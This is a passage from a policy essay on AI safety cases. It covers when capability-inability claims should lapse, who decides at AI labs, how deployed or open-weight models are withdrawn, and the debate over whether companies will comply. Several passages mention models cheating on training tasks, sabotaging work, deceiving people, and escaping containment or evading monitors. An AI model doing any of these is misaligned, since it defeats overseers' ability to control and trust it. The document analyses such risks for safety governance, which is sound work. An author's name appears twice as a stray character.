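These rules require a company to review an inability claim or report a change, but none of them makes the claim lapse by default. A company that misses a review may be breaking a promise or a law, yet it can keep relying on the claim until it decides otherwise.

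OpenAI's guidelines do contain a default of this kind for a different purpose. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert during training within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Under the other rules, work continues if nobody acts.

A developer could write the same default into an unreliability argument. The claim would expire on a stated date unless a named person renewed it with new evidence, and it would expire sooner if a required measurement was more than a few weeks late. The claim would also lapse when a test became saturated, because a test that can no longer set an upper limit on the model's horizon doesn't provide a valid measurement, and the developer could not rely on old results instead.

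Such a clause could end a claim about a harmless model because of a broken test or a busy month, and customers could lose access for no good reason. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because safety cases are supposed to adapt to the system and its setting. But a fixed trigger can simply set when people have to stop relying on the old judgment of whether a system is safe and make a new one.

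### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Both have to approve the report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

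卜 describes a stricter procedure in OpenAI's guidelines for training. Someone from outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

The voting rule matters when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose three leaders each have an independent 50% chance of recognising that an argument has failed. If any of them can stop the run, it stops 88% of the time. If two must agree, it stops 50% of the time, and if all three must agree, 13%. But leaders of one company who read the same documents and want the same product to succeed are hardly independent, so the advantage of letting any one leader stop the run is probably smaller.

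Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can, where necessary, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission would first have to learn that the company's safety argument no longer holds.

### Models already in use

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond in stages by lowering the limit on how long the agent works, removing some tools, restricting risky tasks to vetted customers, and finally shutting the model down. A token limit might give the developer some time, since long attacks use many tokens. But an attacker could split the work among several accounts, so the limit can't replace the failed argument for long.

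A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can stop distributing the files, publish the new test results, and warn the companies or agencies most likely to face an attack. These steps may help defenders prepare, but they don't restore the argument. A withdrawal plan therefore has to be complete before the developer publishes a model openly, and has to work without anyone's cooperation. For an openly published model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, the argument has to hold indefinitely, so the developer would need a reason to think that the model will never become reliable enough, or that defences will improve faster than the tools people build around it.

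Even a quick withdrawal offers limited protection if other models can do the same dangerous tasks. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading models at hacking. If that gap persists, shutting down a dangerous service delays attackers by roughly four months, which helps mainly if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

### Preparing the replacement

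If the inability argument fails and nothing can replace it, the developer must either shut down the service or run it without a safety argument. Customers may depend on the service by then, and the developer will have strong reasons to question the measurement instead. It will be much easier for the developer to admit that the old argument has failed if a replacement is already working.

Building and testing good safeguards can take longer than the argument lasts. In the earlier example, the agent's horizon would grow from 5 hours to the limit of 11.1 hours in a little over four months. If the developer needs six months for the safeguards, it can't wait for the first alarm and has to start nearly two months before release.

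In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic anticipates such a change in safety arguments about AI systems sabotaging important work. These arguments "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to restrict what models can reach, review their code, monitor their behaviour and gather evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive people. Evidence that models can't carry out sabotage unnoticed can still be used, but only as one part of the argument.

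OpenAI's guidelines describe three kinds of replacement, according to 卜:

- Better training makes it less likely that a model learns unwanted behaviour. Staff look for flaws in the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating.
- Containment limits the damage a model can do. OpenAI wants several layers of protection around the systems in which models train, and testers who keep trying to break through them.
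- Monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour while it is happening. Tamper-proof records of what agents did also let investigators trace a problem afterwards.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, better training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. None of these measures depends on the model losing track of what it is doing in a long task. But a more capable model may find new ways to escape containment or evade the monitors, so the new argument needs its own indicators and triggers. A developer also shouldn't rely on evidence that a monitor caught every attack by an older, clumsier model.

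### Will companies comply?

All of this assumes that a developer will act when its argument fails. Westover (2026) doubts this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The AI Futures Project essay criticises a proposal to make companies halt development whenever outside auditors find a model's safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The decision to halt would therefore depend on unprincipled judgments made under heavy pressure to continue, and companies might go on as before with "a stamp of approval".

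This objection applies less to a narrow unreliability argument than to a safety case for a highly capable system. A 12-hour horizon and an 11.1-hour limit are less open to interpretation than an argument about a model's motives. But choosing the tests and estimating the length of the harmful task still require judgment, and a company can influence both before anyone measures the horizon.

Westover also warns that the proposal would discourage companies from releasing models to the public and from running tests in which the models might misbehave. Review triggers create a similar problem, since a developer can avoid exceeding a trigger's limit by never running a long test. Having a claim lapse when a measurement is overdue removes some of this incentive, though a company could still choose tools for the test that make a result below the limit more likely.

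Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has also criticised safety cases for AI. As Feakins and colleagues recount, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Companies' incentives make this worry more serious. A company that must argue for safety has reason to look for reassuring evidence. If the evidence is alarming, the company could lose its position by stopping for years while its competitors continue. Its leaders may also sincerely believe that the world is safer if their company leads, so even a responsible company might not stop.

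Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI field's version of the method, which they also criticise. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and that this justification doesn't apply if developers borrow the name without the techniques. This is a good answer to the complaint about evidence, but it doesn't address the point about incentives, because preparing a safety case more carefully may not make a company more willing to stop.

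Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases more modestly, as one way for developers to produce and communicate an explanation of why a system is safe enough. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, of AISI, similarly argue that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, while leaving open questions about how to carry them out. Such an explanation can be useful even if it never stops a release, because outside reviewers can identify the premise they reject.

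There is some evidence for each side so far. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these measures to the Hugging Face break-in and to the company's concern about Astra's hacking ability. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up.

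Companies can therefore stop at some commercial cost. But neither company stopped because a published claim had reached its end date, and both kept the power to decide when to resume. A pause on new releases also doesn't settle what happens to models already in use, including inside the company. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety.

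Companies can also change their promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company could revise a lapse clause in its own policy in the same way.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers choose, or are forced, to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. Westover prefers firm restrictions that apply whether or not a safety case has failed, such as a rule that developers can't use a model for AI research until six months after they make it. Such a rule is easier to check than an argument about unreliability, but it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and six months might not be long enough to make a dangerous one safe.

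A developer can combine a fixed delay with published triggers, so that outsiders have time to test its claim and know what to look for. The triggers will be most useful if the developer publishes them before it knows the results and lets someone else repeat the measurements. Regulators, customers and the developer's own staff could then see if it kept relying on a claim after a trigger had been met.
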